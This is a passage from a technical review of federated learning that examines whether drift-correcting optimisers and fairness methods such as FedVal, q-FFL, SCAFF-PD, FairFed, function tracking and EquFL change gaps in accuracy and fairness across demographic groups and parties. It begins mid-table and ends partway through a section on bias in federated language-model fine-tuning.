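| Income, by sex | −0.021 | −0.014 |
| Income, by race | −0.036 | −0.015 |
| Health insurance, by sex | +0.005 | +0.002 |
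| Health insurance, by race | +0.009 | +0.007 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.000 | +0.002 |
| Employment, by race | +0.006 | −0.001 |
| Age in photographs, by sex | −0.042 | −0.015 |

The EO gap by sex on income would fall from 0.198 to 0.177, still wider than the standalone models' 0.146. On health insurance, all four gaps would widen slightly. None of the changes exceeds 0.042. By comparison, shrinking the weights attached to sex cut the EO gap on income by 0.148, and reweighting the training records, which Chang and Shokri also tried, cut it by about as much.

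Even these small numbers may overstate the role of drift, because centralised training differed from FedAvg in other ways. The centralised income model took about 1,600 steps per pass and 319,000 in total, while each state took 6,400 local steps over the 200 rounds. Both used a step size of 0.1 on this task, but the centralised model had about fifty times as many steps in which to reduce its dependence on sex. FedAvg might have needed a different schedule instead of a drift correction, although its dependence on sex had stopped falling by round 100.

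The other two census tasks support this suspicion. Chang and Shokri trained the centralised model on them with a step size of 0.001, a hundredth of the federated one, which roughly cancels the advantage of taking more steps. The centralised model and FedAvg then had almost the same gaps. But the states' data were also most alike on these tasks, so the evidence cannot separate the two explanations.

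Chance is another possible explanation. The centralised model's EO gap by sex on income had a standard deviation of 0.030 between seeds, while its accuracy varied by only 0.003. With five runs of each method, the 0.021 difference in the EO gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, too little to rule out chance. The 0.014 difference in the DP gap is more than three times its standard error and harder to attribute to chance. A bank or hospital that trains one model could easily see its EO gap change by more than 0.021 if it retrained with a different seed.

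## Rare classes and worst-off parties: where drift correction may hurt or help

In the 2023 income test, every state held records of both men and women, so learning about either sex never depended on a few parties. Smaller groups may be spread less evenly. If only three of ten hospitals treat patients from a particular minority, those hospitals' local models will move away from the others partly because they learn from patients the other hospitals never treat. A method that treats this movement as client drift and restrains it may suppress the only information about that group. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) argue in *FedVal* that methods such as FedProx and SCAFFOLD make a model more representative of most parties, which may make it harder to treat small groups fairly.

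### When drift carries the only information about a group

An example with one parameter shows how FedProx could have this effect. Suppose the parameter affects predictions only for the minority, so its gradient is zero at the seven other hospitals, and the loss at the three hospitals has curvature 1. If every party minimises its local objective exactly, FedAvg covers 30% of the remaining distance to the parameter's best value in each round. FedProx covers 15% with a penalty of μ = 1 and 5% with μ = 5. After ten rounds, the totals are 97%, 80% and 40%. The penalty slows learning about the minority but doesn't change where the parameter settles, so the harm depends on when training stops.

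If the other seven hospitals pull the parameter the opposite way, the penalty restrains them too, and the side with the sharper loss benefits. This is why a larger penalty helped Party 2 at Party 1's expense in the two-party example.

The argument fits SCAFFOLD less well. Its correction adds the average gradient of all parties to each local step, so hospitals without minority patients would also move the parameter in the direction indicated by the three hospitals' records. With accurate control variates, SCAFFOLD spreads information about the group, although the group's weight is still only proportional to its number of records. Valadi and colleagues tested FedProx but not SCAFFOLD.

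### FedVal's tests on missing classes, rare letters and small census groups

FedVal, the method that Valadi and colleagues propose, leaves local training alone and changes how the server averages. The server holds a small validation set with equal numbers of examples from each class. It tests every party's updated model on this set and gives party d the score

S_d = Σ_k [ max(1, (L̄_k / L̄)^s₂) · s₁ · (L̄_k − L_{k,d}) / MAD_k + C · s₁ ].

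Here L_{k,d} is the loss of party d's model on class k, L̄_k is the average of this loss over the round's parties, and L̄ is the average loss over the whole validation set. MAD_k measures how widely the losses vary, and s₁, s₂ and C are constants. The server weights each party's update by that party's score. If the average loss on a class is twice the overall average and s₂ is 3, a party that does better than the others on that class gets eight times the usual credit.

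In the first fairness test, two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were missing from 70% of the parties. Most methods, including FedProx, recognised almost no images from those two classes. FedVal recognised them, but less well when Valadi and colleagues added FedProx's penalty. They suggest that the penalty kept the few parties that had those classes from moving the model far enough.

FedAvg's failure here looks like a result of drift. If every party holds the same number of images, each of the two classes makes up 3% of the pooled data, or 1,500 images. A centralised model would probably learn to recognise many of them. In federated training, most parties spend their local steps learning never to predict these classes. FedProx's poor result may therefore mean that the penalty failed to remove drift, not that removing drift is harmful. The combined run supports the argument better, because adding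 the penalty made a working method worse.

The second test used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,597 writers, each of whom acted as a party. Each digit has about four times as many examples as each letter, and lowercase letters are the rarest. FedAvg classified 32% of lowercase letters correctly and FedVal 53%, while the two had similar accuracy on the more common characters. FedProx, like FedAvg, was heavily biased towards common characters. Correcting drift might not have helped much here, because a handwritten "c" or "s" looks much the same in upper and lower case, and even a centralised model would tend to guess the more common capital. FedVal's balanced validation set in effect gives rare characters more weight in the objective.

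The third test is the closest to group fairness. Using the same kind of census data as Chang and Shokri, Valadi and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes across 40 parties, 15 of which took part in each of 30 rounds. They measured recall, the share of high earners whom the model identifies. FedVal raised recall from 19% to 50% for the small groups that the model had served worst, while FedProx stayed close to FedAvg. In this test, the server also scored each update by its recall for different groups, so it needed validation records that included the sensitive attribute. FedAvg and FedProx had no such information, so the 31-point gain is weak evidence about drift. Recall also covers only half of the EO gap. A model can raise a group's recall by predicting high incomes for more people in the group, including those who earn less.

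Valadi and colleagues used large penalties, with μ from 1 to 5, whereas the original FedProx experiments went no higher than 1. With μ = 5 and the step size of 0.005 used for the images, a party can move no further than about 40 full steps of similar gradients would take it, however long it trains. A smaller penalty might have done less harm, but it would also have made FedProx more like FedAvg. Most of the published figures come from each method's worst run, so they show how badly a method can fail but not how it does on average.

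Missing classes are also a harsher test than missing demographic groups. A party with no cat photographs learns never to predict "cat", but a party with no Alaska Native records still learns how education and working hours relate to income, and much of that may apply to Alaska Natives too. The near-zero accuracy on the two missing image classes therefore probably exaggerates how much accuracy would fall for a small demographic group.

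### Objectives that give badly served parties more weight

FedVal needs validation data at the server. Other methods use the parties' own losses to decide who needs more weight. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, point out that the people who use a model may differ from those whose data trained it. If most of the training data come from expensive phones popular with software engineers, the model may suit other users badly. Their method looks for a model that does well under any weighting of the parties:

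minimise over w the maximum over λ of Σ_k λ_k F_k(w).

The weights λ_k are non-negative and sum to 1. With no other restriction, the maximum is reached by putting all the weight on the party with the highest loss, so the method minimises the loss of the worst-off party.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed a less extreme objective called q-FFL:

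minimise Σ_k p_k / (q + 1) · F_k(w)^(q+1),

where p_k is party k's share of the data. The gradient of this expression multiplies party k's ordinary gradient by F_k(w)^q, so parties with high losses have more influence. With q = 0 this is the pooled loss, and as q grows it approaches the agnostic objective. In the two-party example, the objectives lead to the following models:

| Objective or method | Model | Loss of Party 1 | Loss of Party 2 | Average loss |
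|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled loss (q = 0) | 8.00 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 7.16 | 25.6 | 16.1 | 20.9 |
| q-FFL, q = 5 | 6.81 | 23.2 | 20.4 | 21.8 |
| Agnostic | 6.67 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| FedAvg, ten local steps of 0.1 | 6.04 | 18.2 | 31.3 | 24.8 |

Removing FedAvg's drift changes which party is worst off but barely changes the highest loss. The agnostic objective cuts the highest loss by nearly a third but leaves Party 2 worse off.

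Li and colleagues compared q-FFL with the ordinary objective on four tasks. Each cell gives percentage accuracy with q = 0, then with the chosen q.

| Task | Chosen q | Average | Worst 10% of parties | Best 10% of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 1 | 80.8 / 79.0 | 18.8 / 31.1 | 100 / 100 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 / 87.7 | 43.0 / 69.9 | 95.7 / 94.0 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1 | 65.1 / 66.5 | 15.9 / 23.0 | 100 / 100 |
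| Shakespeare, next character | 0.001 | 51.1 / 52.1 | 39.7 / 42.1 | 72.9 / 69.0 |

The worst-off parties gained 2 to 27 points, while average accuracy changed by less than 2 points. The parties run ordinary local steps, as in FedAvg, and the server then scales each party's update according to its loss, so these gains did not come from correcting drift.

In a further test on the Adult income data, one party held the records of people with a PhD and the other held everyone else's. Accuracy for the PhD party was 69.9% with the ordinary objective, 73.0% with the agnostic method, and 74.4% with q-FFL at its highest setting. Accuracy for everyone else fell from 83.3% with the ordinary objective to 82.6% and 82.4%, respectively. Each party in this test was also a group of people, so equal accuracy across parties meant equal accuracy across groups, which is rarely the case when the parties are hospitals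 or states.

Mohri and colleagues note that the protected sets of data don't have to correspond to parties. If each set contains the records of one demographic group, their objective minimises the loss of the worst-off group. They add that this cannot correct discrimination already present in the training data, such as records in which women are paid less for the same work. Very small sets weaken the guarantee that the model will do well on new data. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) therefore protects collections of devices instead of single devices, which typically hold only a few hundred examples each.

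### SCAFF-PD: a robust objective with corrected local steps

Training for the worst-off party still involves local steps, so drift can still pull the model away from the solution. Yu, Karimireddy and colleagues (2023), in *SCAFF-PD*, combined an objective of this kind with SCAFFOLD's correction. SCAFF-PD subtracts a penalty from the agnostic objective:

minimise over w the maximum over λ of Σ_k λ_k F_k(w) − (ρ / 2N) · Σ_k (Nλ_k − 1)².

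Here N is the number of parties. The penalty discourages weights far from 1/N. With ρ = 0 this is the agnostic objective, and a very large ρ gives the plain average of the parties' losses. A round runs as follows:

1. Each party sends the server its loss and its gradient c_k at the global model.
2. The server raises the weights of parties with high losses, taking into account how the losses have changed since the previous round.
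3. The server averages the gradients with the new weights and sends the result, c, to the parties.
4. Each party takes SCAFFOLD's corrected local steps, using these values of c_k and c.
5. The server combines the parties' changes with the same weights.

Both parts of the correction come from the current round, as in Mime. For strongly convex losses and exact gradients, Yu and colleagues prove that the squared distance from the solution falls in proportion to 1/R² after R rounds, and exponentially when ρ > 0.

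They tested the method with 20 parties, training a linear classifier on features from an existing image network so that the losses are convex. They divided the images among the parties using a Dirichlet distribution, then removed 70% of the training images from 30% of the parties. Each cell gives average accuracy, then accuracy for the worst-off 20% of parties. DRFA is a 2020 method that optimises a robust objective without correcting drift.

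| Images | Dirichlet parameter | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD | DRFA | SCAFF-PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 38.8 / 15.9 | 38.8 / 15.6 | 37.4 / 14.7 | 46.5 / 26.8 | 49.0 / 29.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 36.0 / 24.4 | 35.9 / 24.6 | 35.3 / 24.8 | 41.6 / 27.7 | 42.1 / 28.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 36.6 / 26.5 | 36.5 / 26.5 | 35.6 / 25.6 | 43.2 / 32.0 | 43.7 / 32.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.01 | 33.7 / 18.2 | 33.7 / 18.1 | 31.8 / 15.9 | 36.8 / 22.3 | 41.3 / 25.3 |
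| TinyImageNet | 0.05 | 31.5 / 23.5 | 31.5 / 23.6 | 30.4 / 22.6 | 37.4 / 28.4 | 39.3 / 30.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.1 | 35.1 / 27.6 | 35.0 / 27.6 | 34.6 / 27.3 | 37.4 / 28.4 | 41.2 / 29.8 |

DRFA's results in the last two rows are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

Correcting drift under the ordinary objective did little for the worst-off parties. FedProx stayed within 0.4 points of FedAvg, and SCAFFOLD was slightly worse than FedAvg in five of the six rows. SCAFFOLD was also behind FedAvg in a test with 50 parties, but 2.3 points ahead on CIFAR-10. The robust objective made a larger difference. In the first row, SCAFF-PD beat FedAvg by 13.4 points for the worst-off parties, and DRFA, which does not correct drift, beat FedAvg by 10.8. The other 2.6 points came from the correction together with SCAFF-PD's faster way of updating the weights.

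Some of these gains may have arisen because the other methods were not fully trained. SCAFF-PD gave up some average performance by design, yet its average accuracy was 6 to 10 points above FedAvg's. The q-FFL results also look wrong for a method that favours badly served parties. In the first row's setting, its accuracy for the worst-off parties was 5.4%, about a third of FedAvg's.

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Communication-Efficient Federated Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that SCAFF-PD applies only to convex problems and needs each party's full data in every round. One of their methods uses small batches and takes Adam-type steps at the parties, whereas FedOpt would take them only at the server. It weights each party in proportion to exp(F_k/λ), where F_k is the party's loss and λ is a single constant. With λ = 1, a party whose loss is 1 higher than another's gets about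 2.7 times the weight. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (2026) and *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) assume, as Mohri and colleagues did, that the model's users are an unknown mixture of the parties' populations.

### A 2025 method that lets only some parties train

Krouka, Ben Issaid and Bennis (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization*, propose DRDM, which combines the agnostic objective with the correction from FedDyn. The server picks each round's parties with probabilities equal to their weights λ_k, so badly served parties train more often. A local step is

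y ← y − η · (∇F_k(y) − h_k + μ(y − w)),

where h_k is the party's stored gradient and the last term is FedProx's penalty. If h_k matches the party's gradient at the global model w, the party stays there. After each round, a random sample of parties reports losses, and the server uses these to update the weights.

Krouka and colleagues trained a small image network on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, with 20 of 30 parties taking part in each round. The table shows results averaged over ten runs, with equal amounts of data at every party. Each cell gives average accuracy, then accuracy for the worst-off party.

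| Method | Dirichlet parameter 0.1 | Dirichlet parameter 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.1 / 68.4 | 86.2 / 80.7 |
| SCAFFOLD | 87.5 / 75.2 | 87.1 / 82.0 |
| DRFA | 85.3 / 74.8 | 86.3 / 81.8 |
| SCAFF-PD | 85.6 / 78.2 | 87.6 / 83.1 |
| DRDM | 95.4 / 91.6 | 95.7 / 92.8 |

For the worst-off party, SCAFFOLD beat FedAvg in all seven settings that Krouka and colleagues tabulate, by 0.6 to 6.8 points. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, it did about as well as DRFA's robust objective. This conflicts with the results of Yu and colleagues and those of Baumgart and colleagues, who found accuracy slightly more uneven under SCAFFOLD than under FedAvg. The three studies used different models and data, so it is unclear which difference matters.

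DRDM's lead is harder to interpret. Its average accuracy was more than eight points higher even when the data were less uneven, which suggests that it trained faster and that the other methods had not finished training. The baselines did not include FedDyn by itself, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the robust objective from that of FedDyn's correction.

### Even accuracy across parties, unequal treatment within them

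Raising accuracy for the worst-off party can widen the gap between men and women there. Suppose a lender has data on 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group would repay. The model correctly classifies 70% of those who would repay and 70% of those who would default, for both sexes, so the EO gap is zero. At another lender in the federation, the model is 80% accurate. Robust training then gives the first lender more weight, and the model now correctly classifies 90% of that lender's male applicants in both categories but still only 70% of the women. Accuracy at the first lender rises to 80%, matching the second lender, but the EO gap at the first lender grows from zero to 0.20.

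The objective allows this because a party's weight multiplies its whole loss. If s_k is the share of women in party k's records, the robust objective is

Σ_k λ_k · [s_k · F_k(w; women) + (1 − s_k) · F_k(w; men)].

Raising λ_k increases the weight of party k's men and women by the same factor, so it can shift the overall balance between the sexes only if the parties differ in their share of women. If women make up between 48% and 52% of every state's records, no choice of state weights can move women's share of the total weight outside that range. If women are concentrated at a few badly served parties, raising those parties' weights may help women, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between the sexes at any one party.

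Mohri and colleagues suggest protecting demographic groups instead of parties, so that the objective directly rewards better performance on a badly served sex or race. Methods built to reduce demographic gaps go further, because two groups can have equal accuracy but different false positive and false negative rates. Suppose half of each sex would repay a loan, and a lender approves 90% of the men who would repay and 50% of the men who would default, but 50% of the women who would repay and 10% of the women who would default. The lender is right about 70% of each sex, yet its EO gap is 0.40.

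## Methods that target group gaps directly, and how they combine with these optimisers

Methods such as SCAFF-PD raise the weight of whole parties. Other methods act on demographic groups directly, and their results help show how small the effect of drift correction is. On the income task, reweighting the training records, one of the simplest fairness methods, narrowed the EO gap by sex by 0.153. Matching the centralised model would have narrowed it by 0.021, about a seventh as much.

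### Reweighting records by group and outcome

Kamiran and Calders (2012) developed reweighting for ordinary, centralised training in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. A record from group g with outcome y receives the weight

n_g · n_y / (n · n_{g,y}),

where n is the number of records, n_g the number from the group, n_y the number with the outcome, and n_{g,y} the number with both. Suppose a state has records of 100 men, 60 of whom earn more than $50,000, and 100 women, 30 of whom do.

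| | Men, high income | Men, low income | Women, high income | Women, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Weight of each record | 0.75 | 1.38 | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| Total weight | 45 | 55 | 45 | 55 |

In the weighted data, 45% of each sex have a high income. Sex alone no longer predicts income, so the model is less likely to rely on it.

*Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning* (Abay et al., 2020) applies the method to federated learning. In the local version, each party calculates weights from its own records and shares nothing extra. In the global version, the server collects counts from the parties, with noise added for privacy, and calculates one set of weights for all parties.

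When Chang and Shokri applied local reweighting by sex to the income task, the EO gap by sex fell from 0.198 to 0.045, below the 0.146 of the standalone models, while accuracy fell from 78.5% to 78.1%. The size of the effect fits their finding that the gap arises mainly because the model uses sex directly.

The EO gap by race stayed near 0.52 because the weights did not depend on race. Reweighting by race would be harder with 1,000 records per state. If 35% of a state's residents have a high income but only one of the ten people from some group does, that person's record gets a weight of 3.5, and the model learns a lot from one person's peculiarities. If nobody in the group has a high income, there is no high-income record to weight up.

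### Why local and global weights can conflict

Local and global weights can lead to different models. In the earlier admissions example, where most women apply to the stricter Department A, local weights are all 1 because neither department has a gap. Under global weights, an accepted woman counts 1.92 times and an accepted man 0.68 times. The table shows the percentage accepted in the weighted records.

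| | Women at A | Men at A | Women at B | Men at B | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local weights | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 26 | 74 |
| Global weights | 42 | 8 | 92 | 58 | 50 | 50 |

A model that reproduced the globally weighted rates would close the pooled gap but create a local demographic parity gap of about a third at each department.

### FairFed: changing the parties' weights

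FairFed tries to reduce the pooled gap while each party debiases only its own data. It measures the gap as the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable predictions minus the other group's, among people whose true outcome is favourable. A negative value means that the disadvantaged group does worse. A round has five steps:

1. Each party debiases its data, for example by reweighting, and trains the model locally.
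2. Each party tests the current global model on its own records. The server combines the results into the pooled gap F, using a protocol that reveals only totals.
3. Each party calculates Δ_k = |F − F_k|, the distance between the pooled gap and its local gap F_k. If F_k is undefined because one group has no favourable outcomes there, the party uses the difference in accuracy instead.
4. The party's weight changes from ω_k to ω_k − β(Δ_k − Δ̄), where Δ̄ is the average of all Δ_k and β sets the strength of the adjustment.
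5. The server averages the local models with the new weights, rescaled to add up to 1.

The weights start at the parties' data shares, and with β = 0 they stay there, as in FedAvg. Suppose three equally large parties have local gaps of 0, −0.10 and −0.20, and the pooled gap is −0.10. With β = 0.5, their weights change from 0.333 each to 0.317, 0.367 and 0.317. The party with no gap loses as much weight as the party with the largest gap, because the formula shifts weight to parties whose local gaps are closer to the pooled gap. FairFed relies on the local debiasing to make the more heavily weighted updates fairer.

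The formula can also produce negative weights. Wyoming holds 0.2% of the records in FairFed's census test, so with β = 1 its weight would turn negative if its Δ_k exceeded the average by more than about 0.002.

*FairFed* reports tests on the Adult income data and on COMPAS, a dataset on whether criminal defendants reoffend. The sensitive attribute is sex in Adult and race in COMPAS. A Dirichlet distribution controlled how unevenly the groups were spread across the parties. The table gives the pooled gap, averaged over 20 runs, for the most and least even divisions.

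| Method | Adult, uneven | Adult, even | COMPAS, uneven | COMPAS, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.174 | −0.180 | −0.065 | −0.078 |
| Best local debiasing | 0.052 | 0.014 | −0.055 | −0.035 |
| Global reweighting | −0.030 | 0.010 | −0.060 | −0.077 |
| FairFed with local reweighting | −0.017 | 0.013 | −0.057 | −0.061 |

In these tests, FedAvg's pooled gap was no smaller when clients had nearly identical data, and therefore little drift, so drift can't be the main cause of the gap. On Adult, local reweighting under FairFed removed about 90% of the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. FairFed's advantage over local debiasing alone was clearest when the groups were unevenly distributed across clients.

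Another test used 1.66 million census records from the 50 states and Puerto Rico and compared white people with everyone else. The pooled gap was −0.062 with FedAvg. Local reweighting widened it slightly to −0.066, and FairFed narrowed it to −0.050. Accuracy stayed at about 80%.

Local reweighting may have worked better by sex than by race because every state has similar numbers of men and women, while the share of white residents ranges from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont. The comparison is rough, though, because Chang and Shokri averaged local gaps, while FairFed targets the gap in the pooled data.

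FairFed's largest improvement was in predicting stress in three groups of hospital workers (1,560 records), where the gap between women and men shrank from −0.199 to 0.004. But the model was right only 55.6% of the time, and always predicting "not stressed" would have been right about 53%.

### Function tracking: a penalty on the pooled gap

Parties could instead add a fairness penalty to their training loss. Rychener, Kuhn and Hu (2025) prove in *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking* that, for any penalty on the difference between two groups' predictions, the penalty on the pooled data can differ from the weighted sum of the penalties computed at each party. In the earlier example of two hospitals with opposite gaps, the pooled gap is zero, so the pooled penalty is zero, but both local penalties are positive, so their weighted sum is positive too. To reduce the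 pooled gap, each party therefore needs some information about the others' predictions.

Function tracking supplies it through a small sample of predictions. Its penalty is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions using a function κ that measures how similar two predictions are:

average κ(a, a′) + average κ(b, b′) − 2 · average κ(a, b).

Here a and a′ are predictions for randomly chosen women, and b and b′ for randomly chosen men. If κ(a, b) = ab, this is simply the squared difference between the two average predictions. Rychener and colleagues used a distance-based function that compares the whole distributions. Each round adds three steps to FedAvg:

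1. The server collects a sample of the current model's predictions for women and men across the parties, and sends it to every party in the round.
2. For each of its own predictions p, a party calculates C(p), the average similarity to the sampled predictions for women minus the average similarity to those for men.
3. The party adds 2λ · (α_women · average C over its women − α_men · average C over its men) to its loss. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and each α is the group's share of the party's records divided by its share of all records.

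Suppose κ(a, b) = ab and the average prediction is 0.3 for women and 0.5 for men. Then C(p) = −0.2p, and the penalty pushes women's predictions up and men's down at every party, even one whose own averages are equal.

The extra traffic is small because each prediction is a single number. Samples of 50 per group were enough in the experiments, but samples of 20 were too noisy. The gradient of the penalty is correct on average at the start of a round but becomes biased during local training, because the sampled predictions come from the old model. Fresh samples in the next round stop this error from building up. Rychener and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the number of rounds needed grows at the same rate as for FedAvg.

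In their artificial test, ten parties held equal numbers from two groups, and the outcome depended only on inputs other than group membership. At five parties, those inputs gave almost everyone in the first group a favourable outcome and almost nobody in the second, and at the other five the pattern was reversed. A local fairness penalty badly distorted the model, while function tracking kept its accuracy close to that of centralised training and its pooled gap small. A perfectly accurate model has a pooled DP gap of zero on this data, but its local DP gap is about 0.998 at every party, nearly the largest possible. Its EO gap is zero everywhere because it makes no errors.

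On crime statistics for 1,994 US communities, grouped by state, function tracking and FairFed both balanced accuracy and pooled fairness about as well as centralised training. Mohri and colleagues' agnostic method, which protects whole parties, did not produce group fairness. On COMPAS, with three parties divided by defendants' age, a local penalty lost much of its accuracy once the pooled gap fell below 0.1. Function tracking remained about as accurate as centralised training down to a gap of about 0.05. However, its step size was 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the local penalty, so tuning or reduced drift may explain some of its advantage.

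Function tracking came this close to centralised training even though the parties made 50 passes over their data per round and the server used ordinary averaging. Over most of that range, a drift correction could have improved the results only slightly.

### EquFL: a fairness step at the server

*When the Server Steps In* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes EquFL, which leaves local training unchanged. The server saves each global model during the early rounds. It then constructs artificial records to stand in for the parties' data, such that training on them takes the model from one saved version to a later one.

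In every later round, the server uses the artificial records to calculate a fairness loss. For the EO gap, this is the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' average losses, taken separately for each true outcome. If g₀ is the gradient of this loss and u the parties' combined gradient, the server updates the model by

w_{t+1} = w_t − η(u + γg₀),

where γ sets the strength of the fairness step. The artificial records contain the sensitive attribute as an ordinary input, so the method seems to require a model that receives it.

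The table gives results for income by sex, with the states and Puerto Rico as parties. FedFB is an earlier method that adjusts group weights during training.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | EO gap | DP gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 74.9 | 0.061 | 0.093 |
| Local reweighting | 73.9 | 0.048 | 0.079 |
| FairFed | 75.3 | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| FedFB | 74.2 | 0.041 | 0.059 |
| Random updates | 72.2 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
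| EquFL, targeting the EO gap | 70.8 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| EquFL, targeting the DP gap | 70.4 | 0.042 | 0.027 |

EquFL produced the smallest gaps but lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points. The random updates, drawn uniformly between −2 and 2 for every parameter, achieved more than half of EquFL's reduction in the EO gap. Part of EquFL's improvement may therefore come from less accurate predictions. Lower accuracy does not reliably narrow a gap, though, since random updates drawn from a normal distribution reduced accuracy to 70.1% and widened the EO gap to 0.066.

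Yu and colleagues say EquFL cut the racial EO gap by 45%, but in their table the 45% cut is for sex and the cut for race is only 12%. Local reweighting widened the racial EO gap from 0.340 to 0.366, which is consistent with FairFed's census test.

Reweighting by sex also had a much smaller effect here than in Chang and Shokri's test, where FedAvg's EO gap started at 0.198, compared with 0.061 here. Yu and colleagues define each gap on a single dataset and don't report separate values for each state. If they pooled the data, that could explain part of the difference.

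The theory for EquFL supports a weaker claim about fairness than the experiments do. One theorem shows that EquFL converges to the same optimum as FedAvg if the losses are strongly convex and γ shrinks towards zero. Such losses have only one optimum, so the final model would be no fairer than without EquFL. The experiments kept γ at 1 instead of shrinking it. A second theorem shows that each fairness step lowers the fairness loss compared with skipping that step, but this gain can fade as training goes on.

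### Would a drift correction help or interfere?

No experiment with FairFed, function tracking or EquFL combines the method with a drift-correcting optimiser. *FairFed* names FedOpt and FedNova as possible ways to aggregate locally debiased models but does not test either. Rychener and colleagues describe function tracking as compatible with most federated algorithms, but their proofs and tests use FedAvg.

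Yu and colleagues tested EquFL with four other aggregation rules. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter's update, the trimmed mean drops the extreme values, and Multi-Krum and DeepSight exclude suspicious updates. With each rule, EquFL reduced the EO gap by 38% to 42%. But these rules protect against faulty or malicious parties, not against drift. In the paper's formal description, each party sends the gradient of a single batch, so it takes no further local steps in which drift could arise.

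Judging from the formulas, any of the five optimisers should work unmodified with reweighted records, because reweighting changes only the parties' losses. SCAFFOLD or Mime would then bring the model closer to the optimum of the reweighted pooled loss.

FairFed's weights would have no effect on where training ends if they were combined with standard SCAFFOLD. Once SCAFFOLD's control variates have settled, every party moves by the same amount, −Kηc, where c is the unweighted average of the parties' gradients. Averaging these identical movements gives the same result whatever weights FairFed assigns.

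In the two-party example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 should move the optimum from 8 to 7.27, but SCAFFOLD with an unweighted c would still settle at 8. The server would have to calculate c with FairFed's weights, as SCAFF-PD does with its own, and do the same for Mime's average gradient.

FedNova could complement FairFed by removing the extra influence that parties with more local steps gain under ordinary averaging. FedOpt should also work with FairFed, because the server can compute the weighted average change before applying momentum or Adam.

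Function tracking suits Mime better than SCAFFOLD. Its penalty changes with every new sample of predictions, so a SCAFFOLD control variate from an earlier round is partly based on an outdated loss. Mime would compute its correction from the current sample.

### A fair average can hide unfair parties

Even a successful combination could look fairer at the server than it is for the people affected, which *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025) calls the "illusion of fairness". Its software, in a version revised in April 2026, creates federated datasets in which the parties have different fairness problems. In one scenario, the parties disadvantage different groups within the same attribute, such as African-American people at one party and Asian people at another. In the other, some parties have a large gap by race and others by sex.

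Suppose four equally large parties each serve equal numbers of people from two races and both sexes. At two of them, the model has a DP gap of 0.20 by sex and none by race. At the other two, it has a gap of 0.20 by race and none by sex. If both sex gaps favour the same sex and both race gaps favour the same race, the pooled gaps are each 0.10. A server that accepts gaps up to 0.10 would approve the model, although every party has a gap twice that size. A method that targeted only sex would not address the race gaps at the other two parties.

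The parties' interests can also conflict. Heilmann and colleagues describe a face-recognition model trained on people's phones, where each phone mostly holds pictures of its owner's demographic group. Each owner wants the model to work well on that group, but methods that constrain only the group with the largest overall gap may not meet the needs of owners from other groups.

According to Heilmann and colleagues, a client-level study by Corbucci and colleagues (2025) found that a federated model can appear fair on average but be unfair to individual parties or to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. It can also be less fair and less accurate than the models the parties train alone. Mitigation across the whole federation did not always solve the problem, and could harm parties whose fairness needs differed from the majority's.

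*FeDa4Fair* provides eight tabular and four image datasets for testing this. Heilmann and colleagues used them to compare FedAvg with Abay and colleagues' reweighting and with a method that adds a fairness penalty during training. They concluded that no single mitigation strategy suits parties with such different gaps.

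## Language models and hospital records: optimisers and group outcomes in 2025 and 2026

The tests of FairFed, function tracking and EquFL changed how a federation handles groups but did not change the optimiser. Two studies from 2026 compare several optimisers and report results about social groups. One measures stereotypes in language models, and the other measures how well a model ranks hospital patients by their risk of dying.

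### Language models fine-tuned on stereotyped text

Zhao, Fang and colleagues examined what happens when some parties in a federation hold socially biased text (*Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, 2026). The parties fine-tuned an existing language model, training it further on new data. The models were LLaMA 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion), Phi-3 (3.8 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion).

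Zhao and colleagues compared FedAvg, FedAdam and FedProx, with FedProx's penalty fixed at μ = 0.1, in federations of three parties. All three parties joined each of the five rounds and made two passes over their data per round. Each party held either only clean text or only biased text, and the number with biased text varied from zero to three across experiments. The clean text consisted of 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and the biased text consisted of stereotyped answers about gender, race, religion and other attributes. They ran every experiment with three seeds.

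They measured bias with two sets of test sentences. CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences, according to *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025). One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype and the other goes against it. A pair might differ only in whether it calls women or men bad drivers. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) defines the score as the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more likely:

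score = (100 / N) · number of pairs with log P(stereotype) > log P(anti-stereotype).

StereoSet uses sentences with gaps. For each gap, the model rates a stereotyped word, a word that contradicts the stereotype, and an unrelated word (*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, 2026). The bias score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates the stereotyped word higher than the contradicting one.

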